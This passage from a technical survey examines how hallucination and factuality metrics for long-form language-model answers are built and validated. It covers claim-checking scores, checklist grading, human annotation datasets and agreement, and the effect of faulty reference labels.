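Replacing web search with the person's Wikipedia article lowered precision by about 20 points. It also moved two of the training methods from slightly below the untrained model to above it, one of them significantly, so a researcher could report either a gain or no gain from the same biographies. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that web search supported. Given what Zhao and colleagues found about single pages, many of the remaining claims are probably true but missing from the article.

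Many papers also report a score that rewards longer answers. The usual formula, which SAFE introduced, sets a target of *K* supported claims and combines factual precision with progress towards the target:

*R* = min(1, *S*/*K*)

F1@*K* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

For the uranium answer, *P* is 0.60. With a target of 5 claims, *R* is 0.60 and F1@*K* is 0.60. With a target of 10, *R* is 0.30 and F1@*K* falls to 0.40. If the answer added five true but useless facts, such as uranium's atomic number and the year of its discovery, it would have 8 supported claims out of 10. With the target still at 10, *P* and *R* would both be 0.80, and F1@*K* would double to 0.80.

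Song and colleagues set *K* to the median number of claims that the tested models make for each type of task. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs VeriScore with GPT-5, uses the median number of supported claims instead. Either way, a model's score depends on which other models are tested. When Amatya and colleagues raised *K* from 5 to 29, the F1@*K* for biographies by the same untrained model fell from 0.44 to 0.33.

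Factual precision can depend heavily on how replies without claims are scored. One of the trained models usually replied to the general instructions in a few words that contained no claims. Its factual precision was 0.10 if the researchers counted such replies as 0 and 0.78 if they left them out. The researchers also ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, and it produced identical claim lists for fewer than half of them.

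To check VeriScore's verdicts, two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims without seeing its labels. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. If these rates held for all the biography claims, the untrained model's measured factual precision of 0.35 would correspond to a true precision of about 0.57. This estimate is rough because the sample mixed both types of task and the calculation ignores claims on which the researchers disagreed, but it suggests that a low score can be due in large part to incomplete evidence.

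### Omissions and serious errors

The share of supported claims doesn't depend on what an answer leaves out. Min and colleagues illustrate this with a short biography of Mary I of England that recounts how she lost her place in the line of succession, but never explains how she regained it and became queen. Every statement in it could be supported, so the biography could get a perfect score despite omitting the central event.

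A system can also raise its share of supported claims by writing less. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths and found that factual precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. They attribute the drop mainly to the model running out of facts it can state reliably. The longer biography can still be more useful because it contains many more true facts. F1@*K* gives credit for the number of supported claims, but it doesn't measure whether they are the ones the reader needs.

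FActScore also assumes that every fact is equally important, as *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the metric, notes. An answer with nine supported claims and a wrong drug dose scores 0.90, the same as one with nine supported claims and a wrong middle name. A severity rating could distinguish the two, but such ratings bring their own difficulties.

To measure what an answer leaves out, someone has to decide what a complete answer contains. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) does this with checklists for GAMUT, a set of 1,813 questions about photographs, most taken with smart glasses. One question asks what dish is in the picture, what its key ingredients are and how to prepare it. A language model researched each question and drafted a checklist, which people then verified and revised. The checklists serve as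 reference answers, so GAMUT is not reference-free.

A checklist has about 15 items in three tiers: essential, valuable and background. Some questions have many acceptable answers. If a question asks which dishes use a certain ingredient, for example, the checklist might require at least two dishes from a list and give extra credit for more. If the order of steps matters, the checklist includes a separate check for the order.

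A judge model decides whether the answer meets, partly meets, omits or contradicts each item. If *m*, *p*, *o* and *c* are the numbers of items with each verdict, the score for a tier is

*s* = (*m* + 0.5*p* − 2*c*) / (*m* + *p* + *o* + 2*c*)

Suppose an answer meets four of five essential items. If it omits the fifth, the tier's score is 4/5 = 0.80. If it contradicts the fifth, the score is (4 − 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.33. The overall score weights the essential tier at 0.6, the valuable tier at 0.3 and the background tier at 0.1.

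Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 14 models tested, with 58.7 out of 100. It omitted 29% of the checklist items and contradicted 4%. The weakest model, Llama 3.2 11B, omitted 68% and contradicted 8%. Part of the difficulty was recognising the object in the picture. When the question named the object, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose to 73.7.

These results suggest that omissions are a much bigger problem than errors. But GAMUT, like Yu and colleagues' score based on a reference answer, counts only errors that contradict a listed item, so it can miss false claims that a claim-checking metric would test.

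There is also some reason to doubt the ranking, because Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted the questions and checklists and the two highest scores went to Gemini models. Chen and colleagues repeated the grading with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge and got the same order, which makes a bias in the grading unlikely. But both judges used the same checklists, which may favour points that Gemini models tend to make, even though people revised them.

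### Compared with evidence-free metrics

Evidence-free metrics are usually much faster. TIGERScore takes 0.2 seconds per text, compared with roughly 100 seconds for VeriScore and nearly half an hour for SAFE without parallel processing. Methods that compare repeated answers fall in between.

They also cover more kinds of fault. In principle, TIGERScore can report a missing explanation, a digression or a confusing sentence. VeriScore doesn't check for any of these, and it can miss a contradiction between two sentences because it checks each claim separately. However, a metric with a search engine can check recent events and obscure details that no model has learned.

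Evidence helps most with false claims that sound plausible. Min and colleagues also ran their ChatGPT judge without any Wikipedia passages. It accepted 82% of InstructGPT's facts, 90% of ChatGPT's and 75% of PerplexityAI's, while people had accepted 42%, 58% and 72%. The judge therefore rated InstructGPT, the least accurate of the three systems, above PerplexityAI, the most accurate.

That judge dates from 2023, but Qwen3-8B, a newer small model, also tended to accept claims wrongly when it had no search. On a measure of how often a verifier does this, where 100 is the worst score, it scored 89 and 90 on two test sets. Training it to search, as in EAVer, lowered the scores to 42 and 36, which are still high. Much stronger models know more facts and would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

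Metrics that use search tend to make the opposite mistake and reject true claims for lack of evidence, as the 65% figure for VeriScore's rejections shows. They can also accept a false claim if the search returns a page that repeats it. For example, a search to check the claim that uranium is rare could return the same Reddit thread.

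## Human error annotations and how far annotators agree

Researchers test metrics against errors marked by human annotators, who make mistakes too. Annotators miss errors, mark true statements as errors and disagree about where an error begins and ends, which affects how good a metric looks. Their reliability depends largely on the task they were given and what they already knew.

### What HaluQuestQA contains

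Sachdeva and colleagues took the 698 questions in HaluQuestQA from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", along with the highest-voted reply to each. They chose questions posted between November 2022 and March 2023, after GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, so that the model could not have seen the replies. GPT-4 answered each question at about the same length as the Reddit reply, which keeps length from favouring either answer.

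An "expert" here is someone with an undergraduate or graduate degree in one of seven fields. The researchers recruited candidates on Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and also required them to be 22 to 32 years old, live in the UK or US, and speak English as a native language. Candidates assessed ten questions in a pilot, and the researchers kept three people per field. These annotators know the basics of their field but may not know the specific topic of a question. For example, one question asks why nobody can automatically shut down spam call centres, and a computer science graduate may know little about how countries regulate telephone companies.

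For each question, the expert saw both answers in random order and marked passages of five types:

| Type | What the expert marks |
|---|---|
| Question misconception | A false assumption in the question |
| Factuality | A false statement in an answer |
| Relevance | Content that the answer doesn't need |
| Completeness | A passage that lacks detail, or the whole answer |
| References | An example, analogy or source, with a note on whether it helps |

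Hallucinated errors fall mainly under factuality, though made-up web links come under references. Experts had to give a written reason for every error they marked, preferably with a source for factual errors, and could not use ChatGPT or Bard. They then chose the better answer and explained their choice. Each question took 15 to 20 minutes, and the whole set cost about £3,000.

The experts marked about 1,800 spans, or 1.3 per answer across all five types. The first version of the paper, *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Long-form Question Answering* (2024), reported 4,700. The higher count may include helpful examples and sources, which the experts also marked but which are not errors.

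The types are less distinct than the table suggests. One GPT-4 answer claimed that diet sodas can contribute to poor health because of their artificial ingredients. An expert objected that such ingredients don't necessarily do so, and labelled this a completeness problem even though the objection is about whether the claim is true. The guidelines' example of a factual error is the statement that animals generally have a simpler diet than humans, with cows eating only grass and carnivores only meat. They call this "a reductionist view of animal nutrition", but another annotator could reasonably accept it as a simplification on a forum for simple explanations.

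The marked spans also vary in length. Among factual errors, 42% of the spans are phrases, 45% are sentences and 13% are longer. Under the guidelines, experts mark the incorrect text, but there is no rule for how much of the surrounding sentence to include, so two experts could follow the guidelines and still mark different spans for the same error.

### Agreement on the better answer

The only agreement figures for these annotations concern which of the two answers the experts preferred. Sachdeva and colleagues calculated Krippendorff's alpha on about 15% of the data:

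| Field | Questions | Preferred GPT-4 | Alpha | Implied raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 94 | 67% | 0.01 | 56% |
| Chemistry | 96 | 78% | 0.20 | 73% |
| Biology | 110 | 75% | 0.36 | 76% |
| Economics | 110 | 86% | 0.31 | 83% |
| History | 92 | 91% | 0.52 | 92% |
| Technology | 110 | 84% | 0.53 | 87% |
| Law | 86 | 84% | 0.59 | 89% |

The last column is a rough calculation from the two before it, assuming that experts preferred GPT-4 as often on the shared questions as on the rest. In physics, two experts chose the same answer about as often as they would have if each had picked at random, choosing GPT-4 two-thirds of the time. In law, they agreed on about nine questions in ten.

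These figures rest on very few questions, about 14 in physics (15 per cent of the set). If three people chose at random on 14 questions, alpha would have a standard deviation of about 0.15 around zero. The values for physics and chemistry are therefore compatible with no agreement beyond chance, and the order of the fields in the middle of the table means little. The difference between physics and law is probably too large to be due to chance alone.

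Averaged over the seven fields, experts preferred GPT-4's answer 81% of the time. Sachdeva and colleagues attribute this partly to fewer errors and partly to fluent, persuasive writing. Using these preferences to test a metric can be misleading, because a program that always picks the GPT-4 answer would match the experts 81% of the time overall and 91% in history.

The paper gives no figure for how well the experts agreed on error spans, and that agreement could be higher or lower than their agreement on preferences. Two physicists might mark the same false sentence but prefer different answers because one cares more about clarity, which the experts often mentioned in the reasons for their preferences. Two lawyers might both prefer GPT-4's answer but object to different sentences in the Reddit reply.

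Sachdeva and colleagues argue that the low figures reflect the difficulty of identifying detailed errors rather than a failure of their evaluation. That is plausible, but the data can't separate difficulty in finding errors from differences in taste. A later comparison of original answers with automatically revised ones suggests that taste plays a part. The three annotators' average agreement was 0.83 on which answer was more complete, but 0.31 on which was better overall.

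Most answers also seem to have had only one annotator. Each field has about 100 questions, and each of its three experts worked on 35 to 50, which leaves room for only a small overlap. The researchers later reviewed the error marks and the reasons by hand. This can remove careless marks, but it will seldom find errors the expert missed unless the reviewer rechecks the whole answer.

### Checking against a known answer

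Agreement can be much higher when annotators already have the correct answer. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition for programs that detect hallucinations in Arabic answers. One of its datasets, HalluScore, contains replies from 17 models to each of 827 questions, or 14,059 replies in total. Two annotators used verified answers and supporting evidence to label each reply as hallucinated or not. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.94 and 0.98 for every model.

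One item shows how much the verified answer helps. The question is what year the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University, and a model replied "In the year 1945." According to the verified answer, Qabbani graduated in 1945 from the University of Damascus, so the label is "hallucinated". Without the verified answer, an annotator might look up the year, find 1945 and accept the reply.

The contrast with HaluQuestQA does not fairly compare the two groups of annotators, because one figure measures agreement on false claims and the other agreement on preferences. The tasks also differ in ways that would affect agreement on errors. An annotator for HalluScore gives one verdict on a reply and has something to compare it with. An expert reading a long answer has to notice which of a dozen claims might be wrong, research them, decide which words to mark and choose a type of error, and two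 experts can differ at each step.

In HalluTruthQA, a second dataset from the competition, annotators agreed less on finer distinctions even though they had verified answers. The dataset has 4,000 questions on Islamic knowledge, history, science and geography. Kappa was 0.92 for whether a reply was hallucinated, 0.86 for the broad type of hallucination and 0.80 for the detailed type. All three values are high, which suggests that annotators can label detailed errors consistently if they have a correct answer and clear definitions.

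High agreement does not guarantee correct labels. If a verified answer is wrong, two careful annotators will both apply it and agree perfectly. In HalluTruthQA, a specialist in each subject checked the questions and answers before the annotators used them, which reduces this risk. Open questions such as "What causes traffic?" have no single answer to check in advance.

### Graded labels in Mu-SHROOM

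The Mu-SHROOM dataset records disagreement between annotators instead of resolving it. It comes from a language-processing competition at SemEval-2025 in which 43 teams tried to locate hallucinations in answers in 14 languages. The organisers wrote questions that a Wikipedia page could answer, had language models answer them without the page, and selected fluent, relevant answers that seemed to contain hallucinations. Several people, who could consult all of Wikipedia, then marked the false parts of each answer.

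Each token has a graded label, which is the share of annotators who marked it, and a yes-or-no label, which follows the majority. Suppose six people annotate "Uranium is a fairly rare element". Their marks might produce these labels:

| Words | Marked by | Graded label | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium is a | 2 of 6 | 0.33 | Not an error |
| fairly | 4 of 6 | 0.67 | Error |
| rare | 6 of 6 | 1.00 | Error |
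| element | 2 of 6 | 0.33 | Not an error |

The graded labels show that everyone marked "rare", while two people marked the whole sentence. A researcher can then penalise a metric more for missing "rare" than for missing "fairly", whereas majority labels alone would give the two words equal weight.

A graded label doesn't show why annotators disagreed, however. A value of 0.33 could mean that two people drew wider boundaries, knew something the others didn't, or were careless. *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports some odd labels in the Chinese part of the dataset. For example, in an answer about the film director Andrei Konchalovsky, the labels flag only the first two characters of the three-character word for "producer", even though he was a producer.

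Liu and colleagues suspected that marking spans encourages people to skim. They therefore asked 40 participants to correct the answers in a word processor that tracked every change, and treated deleted text as hallucinated. Four people corrected each of the 150 answers, half of them with Google and half with GPT-4o for fact-checking. The table gives the average number of tokens that the annotators identified as hallucinated:

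| Annotators who had to agree | Marking spans | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| At least half | 195 | 269 |
| At least three quarters | 87 | 226 |
| All | 30 | 157 |

When people marked spans, requiring all of them to agree removed about 85% of the tokens that half of them had identified. When people rewrote the answers instead, it removed about 42%. Part of this difference arises because up to six people marked each answer but only four rewrote it, and four people are more likely to all agree than six.

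The average agreement per token was 0.756 for rewriting and 0.462 for marking spans, neither corrected for chance. The lower figure is suspicious because any two people marking tokens at random, at the same rate, would be expected to match on at least half of them. An average below 0.5 would mean that annotators with access to Wikipedia agreed less often than that. The calculation for marked spans may have left out the tokens that nobody marked, on which everyone agreed, so the true advantage of rewriting may be smaller than these figures suggest.

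Rewriting also causes some true statements to be counted as hallucinations. One answer wrongly named *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* as David Sandberg's first film as director, and added that it won the Palme d'Or at Cannes, which is true. The participant replaced the title with *Lights Out* and deleted the sentence about the prize, which no longer belonged in the answer. This was the right way to improve the answer, but counting the deleted sentence as an error overstates how much of the original was false.

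The annotators' knowledge seems to matter too. Participants from outside computer science, most of whom had studied humanities, deleted about a quarter more text than those with a computing background. Many of the questions were about history or art. Whether participants used Google or GPT-4o made no significant difference.

### When specialists check research reports

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better-qualified annotators would solve these problems, using PhD-level specialists in fields such as public health and control theory. Each had published at least one peer-reviewed paper as first author in their area. They proposed six research questions, AI systems wrote long reports in response, and the specialists chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking.

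The specialists then judged about 40 claims per report, a quarter of which were hidden tests with known answers. For most of these tests, the researchers had taken a sentence from a report and inserted a realistic error, such as reversing cause and effect or extending a finding to cases the study hadn't covered. The others were narrow claims that the cited source clearly supported. The specialists knew that there were hidden tests and that their full payment depended on passing them.

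Working without help, they judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. The test set has 143 such claims, 120 of them with planted errors, so a person who rejected every claim without reading it would have scored 84%. The specialists made 56 mistakes. Even if they wrongly rejected all 23 true claims, they must have accepted at least 33 of the planted errors, or 28%. (This assumes that a verdict counted as correct if it rightly accepted or rejected the claim.)

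This shows that qualifications and motivation are not enough to make one person's labels reliable. Specialists might do better on a Reddit answer about uranium, since checking a claim in a research report can require reading several papers. Planted errors may also be harder to notice than natural ones because the rest of the sentence is accurate.

Huang and colleagues propose treating the labels as open to revision, in a procedure called Audit-then-Score:

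1. Specialists label the claims on their own to create the first version.
2. An AI agent checks the same claims. Where it disagrees with a label, it submits its own verdict with evidence.
3. A specialist compares the arguments and changes the label if the agent's case is stronger.
4. The researchers score the agent against the revised labels.

They repeated this with three increasingly capable agents. Accuracy on the hidden tests rose from 60.8% to 80.4% after the first audit, 85.3% after the second and 90.9% after the third.

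The specialists did not simply defer to the agents. The paper's percentages imply the following counts for the first audit:

| Before the audit | Claims | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist wrong, agent right | 40 | 32 |
| Specialist right, agent wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Both right | 64 | 64 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 0 |

They adopted the agent's correction in 80% of the cases where they needed it and rejected it in 83% of the cases where it was wrong. The procedure misses the errors in the last row, where the specialist and the agent both accept a false claim. Nobody objects, so the label stays wrong until a better agent disputes it.

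The audits took less expert time than the original labelling. The whole project took more than 400 hours of expert work. On the test set, the unaided first round took about two thirds of the experts' time, and the number of claims that needed their attention fell from 621 in that round to 182 in the last audit.

A benchmark built this way may favour the agents that helped to revise it. On the final labels, the researchers' own agent scored 83.4% and the best competing one 69.1%, both using GPT-4.1. Versions of their agent had supplied the challenges in the second and third audits, so some labels may reflect how it searches and reasons. This objection applies less to the rise to 90.9%, because the researchers had fixed the answers to the hidden tests in advance. Huang and colleagues recognise the risk for future updates and plan a new expert review whenever revisions have changed more than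 5% of the verdicts.

### What a faulty standard does to measured agreement

Suppose a metric judges a share *m* of claims correctly, and the human labels are correct for a share *h*. If each claim is either true or false and the mistakes are unrelated, the metric matches the labels when both are right or both are wrong:

measured agreement = *mh* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *h*)

The table applies this to three metrics and four sets of labels. The last column uses the accuracy of the unaided specialists in *DeepFact*.

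| Metric's true accuracy | Labels 100% correct | Labels 90% correct | Labels 80% correct | Labels 60.8% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 90% | 80% | 61% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 74% | 59% |
| 70% | 70% | 66% | 62% | 54% |

With labels that are 80% correct, a perfect metric appears to be wrong a fifth of the time. Measured differences between metrics also shrink. The second metric is 20 percentage points more accurate than the third, but the measured gap is 12 points with these labels and about 4 with the worst labels. A test with a few hundred claims could easily miss a 4-point gap or reverse it by chance.

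Rater reliability similarly limits how well a metric can correlate with human scores. In Wang's study of severity scores, the reliability of a single human rater was 0.66. By the standard formula, a metric that gave every answer its true severity would have an expected correlation of √0.66, or 0.81, with one such rater. A metric with a correlation of 0.75 may therefore be close to the best result the test allows. Averaging the scores of several raters raises this limit.

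Faulty labels can also make a metric look more accurate than it is. Suppose the labels are wrong for 20 of 100 claims, and a metric makes the same 20 mistakes. Its measured agreement is 100%, while a perfect metric gets 80%. This is an extreme case, but annotators and models can make some of the same mistakes because they share a misconception, such as the belief that uranium is rare, or rely on the same faulty web page.

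An expert who reads a long answer alone will often miss errors, which leaves the error list incomplete. Suppose an answer contains five false claims and the expert marks three. A metric that reports all five has a recall of 1 but a precision of only 3/5 = 0.60, because the other two count as false alarms. A less thorough metric that reports only the expert's three scores 1 on both. Low precision against a single expert's marks is therefore weak evidence that a metric flags true claims as false, unless someone checks the supposed false alarms.

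Huang and colleagues did such a check on two older sets of claims. Their agent's verdicts matched 84.6% of the labels in SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and 82.0% in Factcheck-Bench, a more general set. After examining the disagreements, they estimated its accuracy at 94.7% and 93.0%. By that estimate, more than half of the agent's apparent mistakes were due to wrong labels, ambiguous claims or other problems with the test.

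The revised figures are probably somewhat too high. The check covered only the cases where the agent and the label disagreed, so it could only raise the estimate. Any false claim that both had accepted still counts as a success. People would have to re-examine a random sample of the agreements to find those claims, preferably with better evidence than the original annotators had.

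## How the metrics are tested against human judgements

A metric can give an answer a sensible score while marking the wrong words, so comparing scores is only one of four kinds of test that researchers use:

| Test | What people provide | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking answers | Scores or preferences | A sensible score given for the wrong reasons |
| Finding the marked words | Error spans | A correct span with a wrong explanation |
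| Judging the explanations | Ratings of the metric's own error lists | Errors that both the metric and the rater overlooked |
| Reacting to planted errors | Correct answers, to which someone adds errors | Natural errors that differ from planted ones |

A metric can do well on one of these tests and badly on another, as TIGERScore's results show.

### Ranking long answers

Jiang and colleagues tested how well TIGERScore ranks answers on 1,600 long-form answers, which four systems had written to 400 questions. They report these values of Kendall's tau:

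| Metric | Tau |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted directly | 0.36 |
| TIGERScore, 7 billion parameters | 0.34 |
| TIGERScore, 13 billion parameters | 0.33 |
| UniEval, the best metric that reads a reference answer | 0.29 |
| BARTScore, the best earlier reference-free metric | 0.29 |
| Llama 2 13B, prompted directly | 0.16 |
| ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs | 0.12 |

The paper had no human ratings for long-form answers, although its opening chart presents its correlations as agreement with human ratings. According to an appendix, GPT-4 compared the four answers to each question in pairs, and each answer's score was the number of comparisons it won, from 0 to 3.

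GPT-4 also wrote the error analyses in TIGERScore's training data. TIGERScore may therefore have learned any stylistic biases or factual errors GPT-4 has, which would raise its correlation with GPT-4's choices. The table shows that TIGERScore reproduces those choices better than the other small metrics do, but not how well it matches human judgements of long answers.

Even the match with GPT-4 is modest. If there were no ties, a tau of 0.34 would mean that the two rankings put 67% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% for guessing. But a much higher value may not have been possible, because GPT-4 was apparently somewhat inconsistent itself. The scores it gave to answers one at a time had a tau of only 0.36 with its choices of the better of two answers.

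The evidence is better for other kinds of text. Jiang and colleagues had real human ratings for summaries, translations, descriptions of data, stories and responses to instructions. The larger TIGERScore model had a tau between 0.31 and 0.42 on these tasks. Long-form answers might well give a similar result with human ratings, but this test can't confirm it.

Later work has nonetheless cited TIGERScore as if it had passed such a test. Sachdeva and colleagues cite the TIGERScore paper for their claim that the 7-billion-parameter version "highly correlates with humans for error detection" in long-form question answering. The correlation reported for that task was not high, and it was not with human judgements.

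This matters because they used TIGERScore to grade answers that a model had revised. Some revisions followed feedback from their own trained error detector and others followed feedback from experts. TIGERScore reported errors in 0.65% of the first group and 2.61% of the second, and the researchers concluded that their detector guided revisions better than the experts did. The percentages fit three runs on 51 answers, which makes them 1 and 4 flagged answers out of 153. A difference of three answers would be weak evidence even from a well-tested metric. (In a separate comparison, people preferred the revised answers to the originals 84% of the time, but that doesn't show whose feedback was better.)

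### Judging the explanations

Jiang and colleagues had human experts assess TIGERScore's explanations by reading 50 of its error lists for each of seven types of task. For each list, the experts judged which errors were valid, checked whether any were missing, and rated its overall quality from 1 to 5.

| | Long-form answers | All seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Listed errors judged sound | 42 of 61 (69%) | 295 of 459 (64.3%) |
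| Lists that missed no major error | 36 of 50 (72%) | 247 of 350 (71%) |
| Lists that missed no error at all | 25 of 50 (50%) | 161 of 350 (46%) |
| Lists rated 3 or more | 36 of 50 (72%) | 248 of 350 (70.8%) |
| Lists rated 4 or 5 | 26 of 50 (52%) | 178 of 350 (51%) |

The paper's abstract describes the explanations as "70.8% accurate", but 70.8% is the share of lists rated 3 or more. In the rating guide, a 3 means that the list identifies some of the major errors and some of its explanations help. Only about half of the lists were rated 4 or 5.

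The first row is probably the most useful for someone checking a long answer. Nearly a third of the errors that TIGERScore listed in long-form answers were unsound. With only 61 errors, the true share of unsound ones could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 43%.

The experts could see TIGERScore's list of errors when they judged what it had missed. A reader who has just seen two errors explained may stop looking for a third, so the figures for missed errors are probably too favourable. GPT-4 also judged 20 analyses of faulty long answers and found 17 free of factual errors. This is weaker evidence than the human ratings, for the reason given earlier.

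The answer about "Stayin' Alive" was one of the rated examples. The human rater accepted both listed errors, found none missing and gave the list a 5, although the first marked span was far too long. The extra length hardly matters to a person, who can use the explanation to fix the answer, but a program that deleted the marked words would have removed a correct sentence along with the wrong date.

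### What it means when TIGERScore finds nothing

Jiang and colleagues also ran TIGERScore on the reference answers, where it should find no errors. The 13-billion-parameter version gave no penalty to 94.5% of the long-form references, and the smaller version gave none to 84.75%. The researchers take this as a sign that the metric rarely flags errors that aren't there in such answers.

Another possible explanation is that the metric rarely reports errors in long answers. A metric that never reported an error would score 100% on this test. Suppose two metrics each pass 94.5% of correct answers, but one flags 80% of faulty answers and the other flags only 10%. Both would score 94.5% on this test, although the second is nearly useless.

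The larger version of TIGERScore readily reported errors on other tasks, penalising about three quarters of the correct solutions to maths problems and four fifths of the reference translations. It behaved so differently on long answers that these results are weak evidence of how it performs there.

The revision experiment by Sachdeva and colleagues provides a better check. They ran the smaller TIGERScore model on the unrevised answers in three datasets. One dataset came from HaluQuestQA and consisted of answers in which an expert had marked something as incomplete. Completeness is one of the four aspects that TIGERScore is meant to assess in long answers.

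| Answers | Share in which the 7-billion-parameter version reported an error |
|---|---|
| References in TIGERScore's own long-form test | 15% |
| Original answers in ELI5, from Reddit | 23% |
| Original answers in ASQA, written by people to resolve ambiguous questions | 35% |
| HaluQuestQA answers with an expert-marked gap | 20% |

TIGERScore flagged about 10 of the 51 HaluQuestQA answers and did not flag the other 41 or so, which an expert had considered incomplete. It flagged a larger share of the ASQA reference answers. This comparison is rough, because the two groups contain different questions and the experts may have been too strict. Still, it suggests that TIGERScore misses omissions, so a score of 0 from this version seems to be poor evidence that an answer is complete.

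This doesn't show whether TIGERScore misses false claims as often, because the experts had marked these answers for gaps. The references can also contain errors, so some of TIGERScore's penalties may be right and some of its perfect scores may be mistakes.

### Finding the marked words

Kartáč and colleagues compared the spans that TIGERScore and their own metric, OpeNLGauge, marked in 40 basketball reports that programs had written from match statistics. Five expert annotators checked every reported error and its explanation. The table includes both the full version of OpeNLGauge, which combines several large models, and the small model trained to imitate it.

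| | TIGERScore | OpeNLGauge, small model | OpeNLGauge, full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors reported | 65 | 308 | 366 |
| Marked a real error | 21 (32%) | 221 (72%) | 303 (83%) |
| Marked no words | 42 | 21 | 14 |
| Marked correct text or words not in the report | 2 | 66 | 49 |
| Explanation correct | 25 (38%) | 119 (39%) | 230 (63%) |

Most of the failures behind TIGERScore's 32% were reports without a location rather than false alarms. When it did mark words, it was right in 21 of 23 cases (91%), compared with 86% for the full version of OpeNLGauge. Its larger weakness was that it located only one real error for every two reports, while OpeNLGauge located seven or eight per report.

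However, the missing locations don't account for the poor explanations. Only 17 of the 42 errors without marked words had a correct explanation, and only 8 of the 21 with a correct span did. The small OpeNLGauge model was much better at marking spans but hardly better at explaining errors. It explained 119 of its 308 errors correctly.

The annotators checked only the errors that the metrics had reported, so the test doesn't show how many errors every metric missed. It was also a small study by the developers of one of the metrics. The match statistics may have been particularly hard for TIGERScore, since they contain many numbers and the metric can process only 1,024 tokens.

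More importantly, OpeNLGauge's 83% can't be applied to open questions, because the metric receives all the facts it needs to check a basketball report.

The gap between the metrics was much smaller when Kartáč and colleagues compared scores. On two sets of news summaries that people had rated for factual consistency, TIGERScore had an average tau of 0.45 and the full version of OpeNLGauge had 0.58. Themis, which gives a score and a short comment but marks no error spans, had the highest value, 0.61. A metric can evidently rank texts by accuracy without being able to locate the mistakes.

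### Testing a detector on HaluQuestQA

The detector that Sachdeva and colleagues trained on HaluQuestQA is closer to the subject because it evaluates long answers to open questions, but it detects incomplete sentences rather than false claims.

The researchers sorted its results into three groups. In an exact match, the detector picked the sentence that the expert had marked. In an adjacent match, it picked the sentence just before or after. Everything else counted as different. They then combined the shares into a weighted accuracy:

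weighted accuracy = 1.0 × exact + 0.5 × adjacent + 0.1 × different

For the trained detector, this is 37.25 + 0.5 × 24.18 + 0.1 × 38.56 = 53.20%. The last term gives credit for wrong predictions. Sachdeva and colleagues describe the weight of 0.1 as a penalty, but a detector that picked the wrong part of every answer would still score 10%. The table gives the results recalculated with a weight of 0 for wrong predictions. For comparison, its last row gives the calculated score of a program that picks one sentence at random from a five-sentence answer in which the expert has marked one sentence.

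| Detector | Exact | Adjacent | Different | Weighted, as published | Weighted, no credit for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, untrained | 24% | 8% | 69% | 34% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 | 25% | 12% | 63% | 38% | 31% |
| Llama 2 13B, trained on HaluQuestQA | 37% | 24% | 39% | 53% | 49% |
| Random sentence out of five | 20% | 32% | 48% | 41% | 36% |

The correction lowers every score and slightly widens the trained detector's lead, so the published formula didn't cause the improvement. But the random program scores higher than GPT-3.5 on both weighted measures, mainly because half credit for a neighbouring sentence is generous in a five-sentence answer. Real answers vary in length and can have several marked sentences, so the random program's 36% isn't an exact baseline. It still suggests that the trained detector's 49% is less impressive than it looks, and that exact matches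 are a more informative measure. The detector exactly matched the human judgement on 19 of the 51 test answers.

GPT-3.5's results also show why consistency is a poor substitute for accuracy. Its reasons were almost identical across repeated samples, with a consistency score of 0.99 out of 1, but it found the right sentence only a quarter of the time.

The sentence test doesn't assess the detector's reasons. The detector gets full credit for marking the right sentence, even if its reason cites one of its invented web references. All the test answers came from the set with marked gaps, so the test can't measure how often the detector would flag a complete answer.

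### Models and people marking the same texts

Newer studies compare general-purpose models with human annotators, and most of them include a figure that the tests above lack, which is how well people agree with one another on the spans. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, used short promotional summaries of hotels. Two crowd workers and several models marked claims that the hotel's description didn't support. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, used translations, with human error marks from the 2023 and 2025 rounds of an annual competition. The table gives the F1 for overlapping spans, ignoring the type of error:

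| Texts | People with people | Models with people |
|---|---|---|
| Translations, 2023 | 0.51 | 0.39–0.44 |
| Translations, 2025 | 0.45 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Summaries of longer hotel descriptions | 0.34 | 0.16–0.26 |
| Summaries of shorter hotel descriptions | 0.28 | 0.20–0.29 |

The two studies counted overlap differently, so figures can only be compared within a row. In most rows, agreement between models and people is lower than agreement between people. For the shorter hotel descriptions, GPT-4o's agreement with people equalled the agreement between people, but only because the latter was so low.

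Models with similar F1 scores can differ in whether they mark more or fewer errors than people do. On the longer descriptions, the two human groups marked 176 and 154 errors. GPT-4o marked 258, often for nonsensical reasons, while Gemma 3 marked 85 and o3-mini marked very few, though accurately. A user who wants to catch every error should therefore choose a different model from one who wants no false alarms, and neither can choose by F1 alone.

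The human labels in the hotel study also had problems. Only 24% of the crowd workers passed both attention checks, and experts at the company behind the study found no error in slightly over half of a sample of the marked spans. A model that marked only real errors would have had poor precision against these labels.

Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) examined such disagreements in *LLMs as Span Annotators*. Six models and a group of crowd workers who had passed a qualification task marked errors in weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports that other models had written from data. The strongest models agreed with the workers about as well as the workers agreed with one another.

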